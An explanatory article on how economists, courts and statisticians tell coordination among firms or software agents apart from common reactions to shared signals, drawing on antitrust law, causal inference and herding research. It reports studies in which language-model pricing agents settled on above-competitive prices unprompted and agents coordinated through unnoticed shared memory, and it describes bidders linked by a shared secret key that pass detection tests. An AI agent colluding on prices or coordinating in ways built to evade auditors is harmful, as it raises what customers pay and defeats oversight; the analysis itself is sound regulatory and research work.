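# Distinguishing coordination among agents from common reactions to shared signals

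## What counts as coordination, and what only looks like it

Firms, investors and software agents often act alike at the same moment. They may be coordinating, meaning that their actions depend on one another through an agreement, communication or a learned joint strategy. Or each may be reacting separately to a shared signal, such as news, a cost change, a public price or a vendor's forecast. Competition authorities need to tell the two apart to catch cartels, and researchers who study financial markets face the same problem when investors all sell at once. Software has made the distinction harder to draw, because programs built from the same parts can act alike without any person arranging it.

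Two petrol stations on the same road might both raise their price by ten cents on a Tuesday morning for several reasons. Wholesale petrol may have gone up overnight, or both owners may use the same pricing software. One station may have raised its price for its own reasons, and the other matched it after seeing the sign. The prices may be set by programs that have learned not to undercut each other. Or the owners may have agreed on the rise by phone on Monday. The US Federal Trade Commission discusses nearly the same case in its guidance on price fixing. It says that a uniform, simultaneous rise could be price fixing, but could equally be independent responses to a higher crude oil price or to publicly posted prices. Evidence that the operators talked and agreed on a common plan would point to price fixing.

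### Reacting, competing and colluding

For a common reaction to occur, each agent only has to receive the signal and have some way of responding to it. It need not know that the other agents exist. Economists who study financial markets call this spurious herding when investors do it. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives the example of a sudden rise in interest rates that leads many investors to cut their shareholdings without copying one another. A shared signal doesn't guarantee a shared response, though. In *Beyond Independent Values* (2026), a study of advertising auctions, bidding agents built on large language models all received the same demand signal. Their bids had a correlation of 0.78 when the agents judged the customer's conversation for themselves, but only 0.06 when they were instructed to calculate their bids.

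Under strategic interdependence, each seller takes its rivals' likely actions into account while pursuing its own profit. This is how ordinary competition works. At a competitive outcome, each firm's price maximises its profit given the prices its rivals charge (Harrington 2019, *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*). Suppose each of two sellers sells 10 − 2p + r units a day, where p is its own price and r the other's, and each unit costs 1 to supply. A seller's most profitable price is then (12 + r)/4, and neither can gain by changing its price only when both charge 4. Now suppose the first seller's cost rises to 2.50. Its price rises to 4.80, and the second seller raises its price to 4.20 even though its own costs have not changed. An investigator could prove that the second price followed the first, and measure how closely, and still have no evidence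 of coordination. The FTC tells companies that they may match a rival's price as long as the decision isn't based on an agreement with that rival.

Tacit collusion adds a threat. Without an explicit agreement, sellers hold prices above the competitive level through strategies that reward restraint and punish undercutting. In the invented market, the two sellers would earn the most together by each charging 5.50, which brings each of them 20.25 a day, compared with 18 under competition. But a seller whose rival charges 5.50 could earn more for one day, 22.78, by dropping its price to about 4.38. It holds back only if it expects the rival to respond by returning to 4. In that case the undercutter gains 2.53 on the first day and loses 2.25 on every day after, so it is behind by the third day. For this to work, each seller must be able to observe the other's price, care about later profits, and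 expect retaliation. Harrington defines collusion by this reward–punishment scheme and insists that high prices alone are not enough, because a government price floor would produce them too.

Whether a learned habit of not undercutting counts as coordination depends on why the agent has it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pricing agents built on language models compete with one another. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to, partly to avoid price wars. An agent that keeps its price up because it expects retaliation is close to tacit collusion. If it would keep its price up whatever its rival did, because its training left it reluctant to cut, then no threat of punishment sustains the price and Harrington's definition would not count it as collusion, even though customers pay the same.

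An explicit agreement requires the parties to exchange assurances, in words or by some other deliberate signal, so that each knows the others have committed. Courts call this a "meeting of minds". The distinction between explicit agreement and tacit collusion matters much more in law than in economic theory. Harrington (2004) draws it in *Detecting Cartels*, an earlier survey of methods, but concedes that he will largely ignore it because the theory is not good enough to support it.

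One way to distinguish these cases is to imagine that the shared signal stays fixed and only a rival's price falls. A seller that reacts only to the signal keeps its price the same. A competing seller moves to its new best reply. A tacitly colluding seller cuts its price further, or for longer, than its current profit would justify, to punish the rival. An agreement might produce the same prices as tacit collusion, in which case only a record of what the parties told each other would reveal it.

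Market data rarely contain such a clean experiment. In the invented market, a move from competition to collusion raises both prices from 4 to 5.50 and takes each seller's sales to 4.5 units. If the sellers keep competing but the cost of supply rises from 1 to 3.25 for both, prices and sales reach the same levels. The two explanations are observationally equivalent for someone who has prices and sales but not costs, because no amount of that data can separate them. Identification means that the data, together with stated assumptions, single out one explanation.

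### Vendors that pool data, and agents that share a model

Some arrangements are hard to classify. For example, a vendor may collect rents and vacancies from competing landlords, run them through one program and send each landlord a recommended rent. The landlords never speak to each other. Whether this counts as coordination depends on where the figures come from. If the vendor uses only advertised rents, its recommendation is a shared signal, like a published forecast. If landlords supply figures they would never show a competitor, one landlord's private information influences another's rent. The landlords are then communicating through a third party, which is coordination as defined above.

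Legislators and courts have drawn the line in different places. Under the New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), software performs a "coordinating function" if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on such recommendations has made an unlawful agreement, even if he has never spoken to another landlord. On September 29, 2026, at the request of the software company RealPage, a federal court temporarily barred the state's attorney general from enforcing that provision. One of the court's reasons, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), was that the provision covers software built on public data as well as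 software built on private data. The separate ban on vendors who facilitate such agreements still stands.

California's rule is narrower. It defines a "common pricing algorithm" broadly, as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price (quoted in the National Law Review). But using one is unlawful only as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained when considering the bill, where someone coerces another person. Under federal law the plaintiff has to show an agreement, though pooled data can help to show it. In a case about casino hotels, an appeals court found an agreement plausibly alleged where rivals had knowingly fed non-public data into one vendor's software (Holland & Knight, 2026). On the reward–punishment definition, pooling data counts as coordination only if the recommended prices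 punish a landlord who undercuts. Firms may also have coordinated earlier, when they chose their software. Harrington (2024) distinguishes firms that decide together to adopt one vendor's algorithm from firms that each adopt it independently.

Separate agents built on one model are a harder case still, because no firm needs to receive a rival's data. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers two firms whose bidding agents run on the same foundation model, a general-purpose model that many companies adapt to their own uses. The agents exchange no messages, and the firms need not know that their bids are linked. In a simulated auction, the researchers removed the part of each bid that the order's visible features could explain. The correlation between the remainders was 0.053 for two deployments of the same model and almost exactly zero for different models.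 The effect was small, and it was absent for some developers' models.

Whether this case counts as coordination depends on the definition. Xu and colleagues define a conspiracy, in their mathematics, as any dependence between the unexplained parts of the members' bids, and this case fits that definition. A court would not count it because there is no meeting of minds, and Harrington would not because nobody punishes anyone. If the model is treated as an input that both agents share, the case is a common reaction. This reading seems the most useful because it identifies the shared model as what would have to change.

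Common reaction doesn't explain everything that copies of a model do. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes primary monoculture, the similarity agents show when nothing rewards it, from strategic monoculture, in which agents adjust their similarity in response to rewards. People and 16 language models answered open questions, such as naming a city or a letter. Some subjects earned a reward for any valid answer, some for matching a partner, and some for differing from one. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. So the agents do take their partner into account, but some similarity remains even when they are trying to avoid it. The remaining similarity looks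 like common reaction. The adjustment is nearer to coordination, since each agent considers the other's choice, but that isn't enough to make it coordination, because two competing petrol stations do the same.

Coordination also does not have to be intentional. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents worked on their own tasks with access to a common store that nobody had told them was shared. When an agent saw another agent's entry in a list, it went on to read an entry by another agent in 213 of 215 trials, and in 280 of 286 trials in a second implementation. One agent's work came to depend on another's through a channel between them. This meets the definition used here, though a court looking for a conscious commitment to a common scheme would require much more.

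### What a correlation can and cannot tell an investigator

Much of the evidence in this field starts from a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two series move together. Two prices that rise and fall in perfect proportion have a correlation of 1, and two unrelated prices have a correlation near 0. Suppose two unconnected petrol stations share the same wholesale and local delivery costs, and each station's price is the sum of those two costs and some independent variation of its own, with variances of 3, 1 and 1. Their prices have a correlation of 0.8 because the shared costs account for four-fifths of the variance in each price.

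Conditioning on a variable means comparing only days on which that variable had the same value or, in the usual statistical version, subtracting from each price the part that the variable predicts. Conditioning on the wholesale cost reduces the correlation to 0.5, and conditioning on the delivery cost as well reduces it to zero. An investigator who didn't know about the delivery cost would stop at 0.5 and might mistake this residual correlation, the part that remains after removing the observed common factors, for a sign of collusion. Harrington notes that competitive sealed bids can likewise be correlated until the analyst controls for the public facts that affect each firm's costs. An analyst can also condition on too much. If two landlords both follow a vendor's recommendation, conditioning on the recommendation removes the correlation completely, whether the vendor was forecasting demand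 or running a cartel.

A screen is a statistical test that flags suspicious patterns for further investigation. Its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and its statistical power is the share of guilty cases that it flags. The probability that a flagged case is guilty also depends on how common cartels are. If 20 markets in 1,000 contain a cartel, a screen with a false positive rate of 5% and power of 80% will flag 16 of the cartels along with 49 competitive markets, so three flags in four are wrong. Harrington uses this reasoning to argue against picking out markets by their structure. He thinks cartels are so rare that even a market ideally suited to collusion probably has none.

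Xu and colleagues construct bidders whose bids depend on one another, while each bidder's own history remains statistically identical to a competitive one. Any test that uses a single bidder's history then has power equal to its false positive rate, so a 5% test flags 5% of conspirators and 5% of competitive bidders, however much data it uses. A conduct test uses more information. The analyst models demand and cost, then tests whether prices and quantities fit separate or joint profit maximisation better, so the result is only as reliable as the model.

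### Why the remedies differ

Authorities can prohibit an agreement and punish the people who made it. According to the FTC, price fixing in the United States carries up to ten years in prison and fines of up to $1 million for individuals, and fines of up to $100 million or twice the gain or loss for companies. When firms only react to the same signal, there is no agreement to prohibit and nobody to charge. It would be absurd to order two petrol stations to stop responding to the oil price. Similarly, Jo, Creel and colleagues (2025) observe in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* that firms are unlikely to be breaking competition law if they choose the same pricing model because it is the best available.

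Their customers may still be worse off. In the model Jo and colleagues analyse, two firms each predict, imperfectly, whether a given customer needs a discount. The more their errors coincide, the worse customers do, because when one firm wrongly refuses someone a discount, the other is likely to do the same. Under some conditions, a firm gives up accuracy to use a predictive model more like its competitor's. That choice is not an innocent reaction, and Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat it as evidence of collusion.

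Acting alike sometimes hurts the agents themselves. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes agents that reason similarly over the same history, all turn to a shared resource at once, and overload it. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one third to take part. When all four agents received the same random identifier, 91% of groups running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous. If the agents had chosen independently, 19% and 22% would have been. The groups' losses were more than three times what independent choice would have produced.

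There was no collusion to prohibit, but the losses were easy to reduce. Giving each agent its own random number brought them back down to about the level seen when agents choose independently. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tests a similar method, in which agents take the less popular option if their private number is below 0.22.

Using different models is the other obvious remedy, and it works better against common reaction than against tacit collusion. In the pricing experiments of *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairing a larger model with a smaller one did not meaningfully deter collusion and could strengthen it, because the larger agent anchored the high price and the smaller one followed. A regulator who mistook such collusion for common reaction and ordered the two firms to use models of different sizes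 might well leave prices higher than before.

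## Theory: why the same data fit more than one cause

*The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, contains the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic account of what a correlation implies. When two events occur together more often than chance would produce, his common cause principle says that the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or something earlier causes both. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes Reichenbach's example of two lamps in one room that go out at the same moment. Both bulbs might have burned out by chance, but a blown fuse is much more likely.

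A common cause has to account for the whole correlation between two events, so the events should be independent when the cause is present and also when it is absent. Reichenbach called this screening off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a theatre company whose two leads usually eat together. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. But on tainted nights both are ill 64% of the time, which is 0.8 × 0.8, so knowing that one actor is ill no longer helps to predict whether the other is.

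An analyst who suspects a shared signal can therefore look for a variable that screens off one firm's price from the other's. But conditioning on only some of the common causes leaves some correlation, as with the overlooked delivery cost, and this is a frequent problem with bid records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also points out that a variable that screens off need not be a common cause. It could be the message through which two owners coordinate, such as a recommendation from a vendor that runs a cartel.

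### One set of prices, four explanations

Two stations' daily prices, measured in cents above or below their usual level, might each equal a shared signal with a variance of 4 plus separate noise with a variance of 1. Each price then has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so their correlation is 0.8, the same as in the earlier example of shared costs.

Now suppose there is no signal. The first price varies on its own with a variance of 5. The second owner looks at the first station's sign and sets a price equal to 0.8 times the first plus independent noise with a variance of 1.8. The second price then has a variance of 0.64 × 5 + 1.8 = 5, and its covariance with the first is 0.8 × 5 = 4. When the variables are jointly normal, the means, variances and covariance determine the joint distribution, so the two markets produce data with the same distribution. With a million days of prices,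 an analyst could measure the correlation almost perfectly but still couldn't tell which market produced it.

The second station could just as well be the leader, or a shared signal and one station's influence on the other could operate together. All four mechanisms below produce variances of 5 and a correlation of 0.8. They differ only in what would happen if an outsider forced one of the prices up.

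| Mechanism | First price | Second price | Effect on the second price of forcing the first up by 10 cents | Effect on the first price of forcing the second up by 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal only (variance 4) | signal + noise of variance 1 | signal + noise of variance 1 | none | none |
| First influences second | varies by itself, variance 5 | 0.8 × first + noise of variance 1.8 | 8 cents | none |
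| Second influences first | 0.8 × second + noise of variance 1.8 | varies by itself, variance 5 | none | 8 cents |
| Signal (variance 2) and influence | signal + noise of variance 3 | signal + 0.4 × first + noise of variance 0.6 | 4 cents | none |

Observational data cannot distinguish the four mechanisms. A common cause alone can always explain the joint distribution of two variables, normal or not. For example, a hidden source could draw a pair of prices from the joint distribution the analyst recorded and send each station its price.

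Assumptions can narrow the possible answers without reducing them to one. In a lecture, *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, the economist Charles Manski (2006) recommended starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how each narrows the range. In the petrol example, suppose influence runs only from the first station to the second and is never negative, and the signal never pushes the prices in opposite directions. The influence must then lie between 0 and 0.8. If invoices also show that a wholesale cost with a variance of at least 2 passes fully into both prices, the upper limit falls to 0.4. Manski warned that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

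Data can sometimes show who is copying whom. Suppose station B raises its price on 30% of days, and station A makes the same choice as B on 90% of days, with mistakes equally likely whatever B does. If an analyst instead treats B as the copier, the error rate is no longer constant, since B departs from A's choice on about 21% of the days when A raised its price but only about 5% of the days when A did not. An analyst who knew that the copier's error rate was constant could conclude that A was copying B. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (Lee and Spekkens, 2015) discusses this kind of test, which fails in special cases such as purely evenly balanced noise. For continuous data, LiNGAM uses noise that is not normal to infer direction, while with normal errors three different causal structures can fit the same three variables, according to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*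 (2026). Neither approach helps much in a collusion case, though. The station example works only if the analyst has already ruled out a hidden source driving both choices, which the parties usually dispute.

A third variable can help if it affects only one of the firms. Two unrelated costs that both feed into one price are uncorrelated overall, but they become correlated among days with the same price, because a high value of one cost must offset a low value of the other. A chain or a common cause leaves a different pattern. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a graphical rule for deciding which causal diagrams are equivalent. *Data-Driven Learning of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Gaussian Linear Structural Equation Models* (2026) notes that even the likelihood, the usual measure of how well a model fits, cannot distinguish equivalent diagrams when the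 relationships are linear with normally distributed errors.

### The reflection problem

Manski showed why comparing each firm in a group with the group's average often fails to reveal what causes the firms' behavior. He compared the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. Someone who knew nothing about optics could watch for years without learning whether the image moved the person, the person moved the image, or both were reacting to something else.

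The usual model is called linear-in-means because each member's behaviour depends on group averages. Adapted to prices, it reads:

y = βȳ + γx + δx̄ + u

Here y is a seller's price, ȳ the group's average price, x the seller's own cost, x̄ the group's average cost, and u everything unobserved. An endogenous effect (β) means that the seller responds to the others' prices. A contextual effect (δ) means that the seller responds to the others' characteristics, in this case their costs. Correlated effects arise when members of a group act alike because they face the same environment or resemble one another. These effects enter through a shared part of u.

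Averaging the equation over a large group in which the unobserved parts cancel out gives ȳ = (γ + δ)x̄/(1 − β). Substituting this back into the first equation gives:

y = γx + [(βγ + δ)/(1 − β)]x̄ + u

The data yield two coefficients, one on own cost and one on average cost, but the model has three unknowns. Suppose both coefficients equal 1. Then β could be 0.5 and δ zero, meaning that sellers follow the average price and ignore one another's costs. Or β could be zero and δ could be 1, meaning that sellers ignore one another's prices and treat average cost as a shared signal. A correlated effect would also fit if an unrecorded delivery charge rose one for one with average cost. Regressing each seller's price on the average price does not give a reliable estimate of β either, for a different reason. Canen and Chadha (2026), in *Empirical Challenges with Peers-of-Peers Instruments in the Linear-In-Means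 Model*, explain that an unexplained rise in one member's outcome changes the others' outcomes too, so the average is correlated with the error.

Even a perfect estimate of β would not establish coordination. In the invented market where two sellers each sell 10 − 2p + r units, with p the seller's own price and r its rival's, the competitive price is a quarter of the rival's price plus terms for demand and cost, so β is 0.25 without collusion. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, lists the reaction functions of competing firms among his examples of endogenous effects.

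In the same work, Manski found that the analyst also needs to know in advance who is in each member's reference group. He imagined a researcher with data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If the researcher assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ability and ethnicity, the data are consistent with achievement that matches the group's and with ability having no direct effect. The same data can also be explained without any group influence if the researcher instead assumes that students compare themselves with others of the same ethnicity, and allows ability and ethnicity to affect achievement directly. Market investigators have a similar problem when they don't know which rivals a seller watches.

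Several kinds of outside information can restore identification. Researchers can assign people to groups at random, so that members of a group have no more in common beforehand than strangers. They can find an instrument, a variable that changes the behaviour of some members and affects the others only through that change. They can also use the network of who watches whom. Suppose station A watches B, and B watches C, but A never looks at C. A cost that only C pays can affect A's price only through B's, so it can serve as an instrument for B's price. Yann Bramoullé and colleagues showed in 2009 that this works if the pattern of two-step connections, such as A's to C, is sufficiently different from the pattern of direct ones. If G is the matrix that records who watches whom, then the identity matrix, G and G² must be linearly independent.

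In many real networks the condition holds only weakly. Canen and Chadha find that these instruments work best at intermediate levels of connection, because few people in very sparse networks have any friends of friends, and in dense networks the friends of friends are mostly friends already. When they reanalysed a study of allied and enemy groups in the Second Congo War with methods that allow for weak instruments, the confidence intervals became much wider and included zero. *Weak Identification in Peer Effects Estimation* (2025) also discusses the difficulty with large, dense networks. This is discouraging for competition authorities, because the network adds no information in a market where every seller can see every other seller's price and the groups are all the same size. Random assignment is more robust, even when people later change their connections. *Estimating Social Effects with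 Randomized and Observational Network Data* (2026) uses randomly assigned initial connections to identify influence in the network that people later form.

### Similar agents choose the same connections

Networks create a further problem because their members choose whom to connect with. Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas ask why Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey may have inspired him, which is contagion. Both may have jumped because they are thrill-seekers, which is also why they became friends. This is homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties. Or both may have jumped because the bridge was collapsing. Holding Joey back would keep Ian from jumping only in the first case.

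Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that when the trait friends share is hidden, observation cannot separate contagion from homophily without strong further assumptions. If Ian and Joey are friends because they share a hidden trait, Joey's past behaviour is a clue to his own trait and therefore to Ian's, which affects what Ian does next. Joey's past then predicts Ian's future even if neither has ever influenced the other. This remains true after controlling for Ian's own past or assuming that every relationship is linear. Similarly, two landlords who rent to the same kind of tenant may choose the same software vendor for that reason, and their rents might have moved together even without the software.

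One proposed way to separate influence from shared causes uses one-sided friendships. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mostly from Joey to Ian, whereas a new fast-food restaurant nearby should affect both equally. Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler used this argument in 2007 to support their claim that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas tested it on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. A hidden trait affected both friendship and behaviour, and people preferred to name friends near the middle of its range. In about 77% of the simulations, the named friend appeared to affect the namer more than the namer affected the friend. A valid test should have shown this in only about half of them.

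Contagion can be identified if the analyst observes the traits that drive behaviour, or those that drive the choice of ties. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest repeatedly splitting the population in half at random, ignoring ties, and checking whether one half's past helps to predict the other half's future. They expect this method to have little statistical power. In a market, a persistent shared signal would cause a worse problem, because it would let each half predict the other with no influence between them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats shared environments as a source of confounding separate from homophily, since people who share ties tend to share environments too.

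### Why the order of events doesn't settle it

If firm A always changes its price before firm B does, B seems to be following A. The standard statistical version of this idea is the Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger. It compares two predictions of B's next price, one using all available past data and one leaving out A's past. If leaving out A's past makes the prediction worse, A "Granger-causes" B.

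Suppose the signal from the petrol example takes a fresh, independent value each day. Station A reacts to it after one day and station B after two, and neither responds to the other. B's past prices don't help predict its next one, so the prediction error has a variance of 5. But A's price yesterday already reflects the signal that B will respond to today, so including A's price in the prediction cuts the error variance to 1.8. B's past prices don't improve predictions of A's price. The test therefore indicates a one-way influence from A to B.

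Transfer entropy measures how much A's past reduces uncertainty about B's next move, beyond what B's own past already does. It can detect non-linear relationships that an ordinary Granger test misses, but like that test, it can be positive when A has no influence on B. For normally distributed variables, it is exactly half of a standard measure of Granger causality, the logarithm of the ratio of the two error variances (Elvira 2026, *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*). Here that gives half of ln(5/1.8), or about 0.51, even though A does not influence B. No statistic computed from these prices alone could rule out influence, because the two complete price histories would have the same joint distribution if B did set each day's price at 0.8 times A's price from the day before, plus noise with a variance of 1.8.

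*Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) describes the same problem with delays of two and four steps. In Elvira's medical example, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, so a researcher who doesn't record breathing may find that one of them appears to drive the other. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) reports Granger's warning that leaving out relevant variables could produce spurious results. It also finds that repeating the test on the series in reverse cannot rule out a hidden common cause.

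The false link disappears if the analyst includes the signal in the model with the right delays. In the petrol example, the error variance for B then falls to 1, and A's price does not improve the prediction. When the signal is unobserved, methods such as tsFCI and LPCMCI can flag a relationship as possibly due to a hidden cause, though they cannot recover that cause. Granger tests can also miss real influence. In a simulated chain of five variables, Elvira found that the share of real links detected fell from 100% to 38% as measurement error increased. A regulator working from noisy or incomplete price records could therefore identify a false leader and miss a real one.

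### Private inputs chosen at random

An experimenter who controls what each agent sees can rule out explanations that an observer cannot. Suppose the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each of two agents and shows each agent only its own result. A's actions must then follow the same distribution whether B's coin lands heads or tails, unless something carries B's result to A. Physicists call this condition no-signalling (*The Bell Experiment, Monadically* (2026)). Shared news, shared training and earlier agreements cannot cause a violation, because the coin tosses are independent of all three. If A raises its price in 50% of 400 rounds when B sees tails and 60% of 400 rounds when B sees heads, the gap is nearly three times its standard error, which is fairly strong evidence that B's result is reaching A.

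The link might be innocent. If B's private input is a lower cost, B will cut its price, and a competing A that sees the new price will respond. The experimenter has to hide the prices until both agents have acted, or the test will detect only that the sellers respond to each other's prices.

Agents that communicate can also evade the simple version of the test. For example, they can share a list of random bits in advance. A answers with the next bit on the list and secretly sends its coin result to B, which uses it to decide whether to give the same bit or the opposite one. Each agent's answers on their own look like coin tosses, whatever the other agent saw. The experimenter has to examine the pairs of answers to find the link.

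In the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, a referee sends each of two players a random bit, 0 or 1, and each player replies with a bit. If both received 1, they win by giving different answers. Otherwise, they win by giving the same answer. The players may agree on any plan beforehand but cannot communicate once they have received their bits. *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (Cleve, Høyer and colleagues, 2010) gives the best possible winning rate under these rules as 75%.

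A fixed plan specifies each player's answer to 0 and to 1. To win whenever at least one player receives 0, A's answer to 0 must match both of B's answers, and A's answer to 1 must match B's answer to 0. All four answers are then the same, so the players lose when both receive 1. Any fixed plan therefore loses in at least one of the four equally likely cases and wins at most 75% of the time. A plan that uses shared random numbers only picks among fixed plans, so its average win rate cannot exceed 75% either.

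Entangled quantum particles are the known exception. Players who measure a shared pair can win about 85% of rounds without exchanging any message. Software agents on ordinary computers have no such particles, so if they win significantly more than 75% of rounds, either information about one agent's bit is reaching the other or the bits were not truly random and private. If B learns A's bit in one round out of five and the agents win all of those rounds, the maximum winning rate rises to 80%. The bound in *Quantum Nonlocality and Device-Independent Randomness Robust to Relaxations of Bell Assumptions* (2025) rises at the same rate, once converted from the score physicists use to a winning rate. A 90% winning rate would therefore require leaked information in at least 60% of rounds.

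A score of 75% or less proves very little. Two players who always answer 0 win exactly 75% of the time, and they could have agreed to do so or just happen to share the habit. The game detects communication during play but cannot distinguish a prior agreement from a common reaction. The bidders Xu and colleagues construct would pass every test in this family. In the secret-key version of the scheme, each bidder feeds the key and public information about the auction round into the same function. They all get the same random-looking number and shift their bids together without needing to know one another's private inputs.

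### When following a signal is rational

Agents can produce patterns that look planned without communicating with or threatening one another. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, in which players receive signals before they act and no player can gain by deviating from the action its signal indicates, as long as the others follow theirs.

Suppose two stations choose each day whether to run a discount. If neither does, each earns 6. If only one does, it earns 7 and the other earns 2. If both do, neither earns anything. Suppose also that the first station discounts on odd dates and the second on even dates. On an odd date, the second station would earn nothing by joining in, so it holds its price and earns 2. The first station expects this, so it discounts and earns 7 instead of 6. Neither station wants to change its behaviour, and neither has to punish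 the other. An investigator would see two rivals alternate discounts without fail for years.

Both stations share the date as an input, so under the definition used here this could be common reaction. But the owners may also have met and divided up the calendar, which would be coordination. The daily records would be the same in both cases, since an agreement that serves each owner's interest every day needs no visible enforcement. To tell which happened, the investigator would need evidence of how the habit began.

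A vendor can improve on the calendar by advising each station privately. Suppose the vendor chooses with equal probability among three options: neither station discounts, only the first does, or only the second does. Each station sees only its own instruction. A station told to hold its price knows that its rival is equally likely to be holding or discounting, so it expects to earn 4 by obeying and 3.50 by discounting. A station told to discount knows that its rival is holding, so it earns 7 by obeying and 6 by holding. Both follow the advice and average 5 a day, compared with 4.50 when taking turns. Bayes correlated equilibrium extends the concept to players who also have private information of their own, and has since been used to analyze rents.

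Based on correlated equilibrium, an auditor can check whether a single agent could have earned more by systematically changing its actions. If so, its behaviour was not the best response to the signals it received. Xu and colleagues show that their linked bidders fail this standard. When the bidders' movements are perfectly aligned, each would do better by responding only half as strongly to the shared number. The lost profit could in principle expose them, but honest bidders also lose money through unexplained errors, and in the simulations the linked bidders lost no more than the honest ones. A threshold high enough to clear honest bidders would therefore clear the linked ones too.

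## Trading records: tests for herding

Economists have searched trading records for herding since the early 1990s, although the records show only what investors bought and sold and at what price, not why. Bikhchandani and Sharma say an investor herds intentionally if she drops an investment she would have made because she finds that others have decided against it, or makes one she would otherwise have rejected because others are investing. Herding is spurious if investors are only reacting in the same way to the same signals.

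Spurious herding can produce two apparent herds trading in opposite directions. Suppose a country lets foreigners buy its shares and bonds but bars its own citizens from investing abroad. If interest rates fall in their home market, foreigners move money into the country, and citizens sell to them. The foreigners then appear to buy as a herd and the citizens to sell as one, though no investor has copied another.

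Copying isn't necessarily coordination, because a fund manager can follow a rival who doesn't know anyone is watching. A reliable test for copying would therefore show only whether one investor's trades affect another's, and even that has proved very hard to establish.

### How an information cascade forms

A manager who doubts her ability may copy others because she would rather be wrong along with them than alone, and one whose pay depends on her performance against a benchmark has a reason to keep her portfolio close to it. Investors may also copy because other people's choices contain information. In Bikhchandani and Sharma's example, investors decide in turn whether to make an investment that is equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is right with the same probability, say 70%. Each sees earlier investors' choices but not their signals.

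Angela goes first and invests only if her signal is good. Bob sees her invest and infers that her signal was good. If his is good too, he invests. If his is bad, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Claire then sees that both have invested. Angela's signal must have been good and Bob's probably was, though he may have tossed a coin. If Claire's own signal is bad, it cancels Angela's, but Bob's decision still raises the probability of a gain to about 57%. So Claire invests whatever her signal is. David learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as Claire and invests too. A cascade begins as soon as the number of people who have invested and the number who have declined differ by two.

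About a quarter of these cascades end in the wrong choice, which is hardly better than the 30% error rate of an investor acting alone. Pooling the signals of 100 investors would almost always give the right answer, but once a cascade starts, later signals never become public. Cascades are also fragile because investors know how little information supports them, so a modest piece of public news can reverse one.

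The example assumes a fixed price, but in a stock market Angela's purchase would raise it. If the price always equals the expected gain given the trades so far, it rises from 0 to 0.40. Bob then buys only if his signal is good, since he values the investment at 0.69 with a good signal and 0 with a bad one. His choice reveals his signal, as does everyone else's, so no cascade starts. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that herding can return if participants don't know how well informed the traders are. Poorly informed traders may then mistake one another's purchases for those of well-informed traders.

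A cascade and a common reaction to good news can both produce a run of purchases. The difference is that investors in a cascade ignore their private signals, which exchanges don't record.

### Counting buyers and sellers

In 1992, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny proposed a measure of herding that many later studies adopted:

H = |p − p̄| − AF

Here p is the share of buyers among the managers who traded a stock in a given quarter, and p̄ is the average of that share across all stocks. AF, the adjustment for chance, is the average gap there would be between p and p̄ if managers traded independently.

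Suppose the usual share of buyers is 50%, and 60 of the 100 managers who traded one stock bought it. The gap is 0.10. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04, and subtracting that leaves a measure of 0.06. The adjustment is larger for small groups. With five managers, chance would produce an average gap of about 0.19.

The same 0.06 can come from news or from copying. Suppose the company announces higher profits, and each manager who reads the announcement decides separately to buy with probability 0.6. Now suppose there is no announcement, but a well-known fund has bought the stock. Each manager has a 20% chance of copying that fund and otherwise relies on her own research, which is equally likely to favor buying or selling. Her probability of buying is again 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The number of buyers has the same distribution in both cases, so no statistic based only on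 that number can distinguish them.

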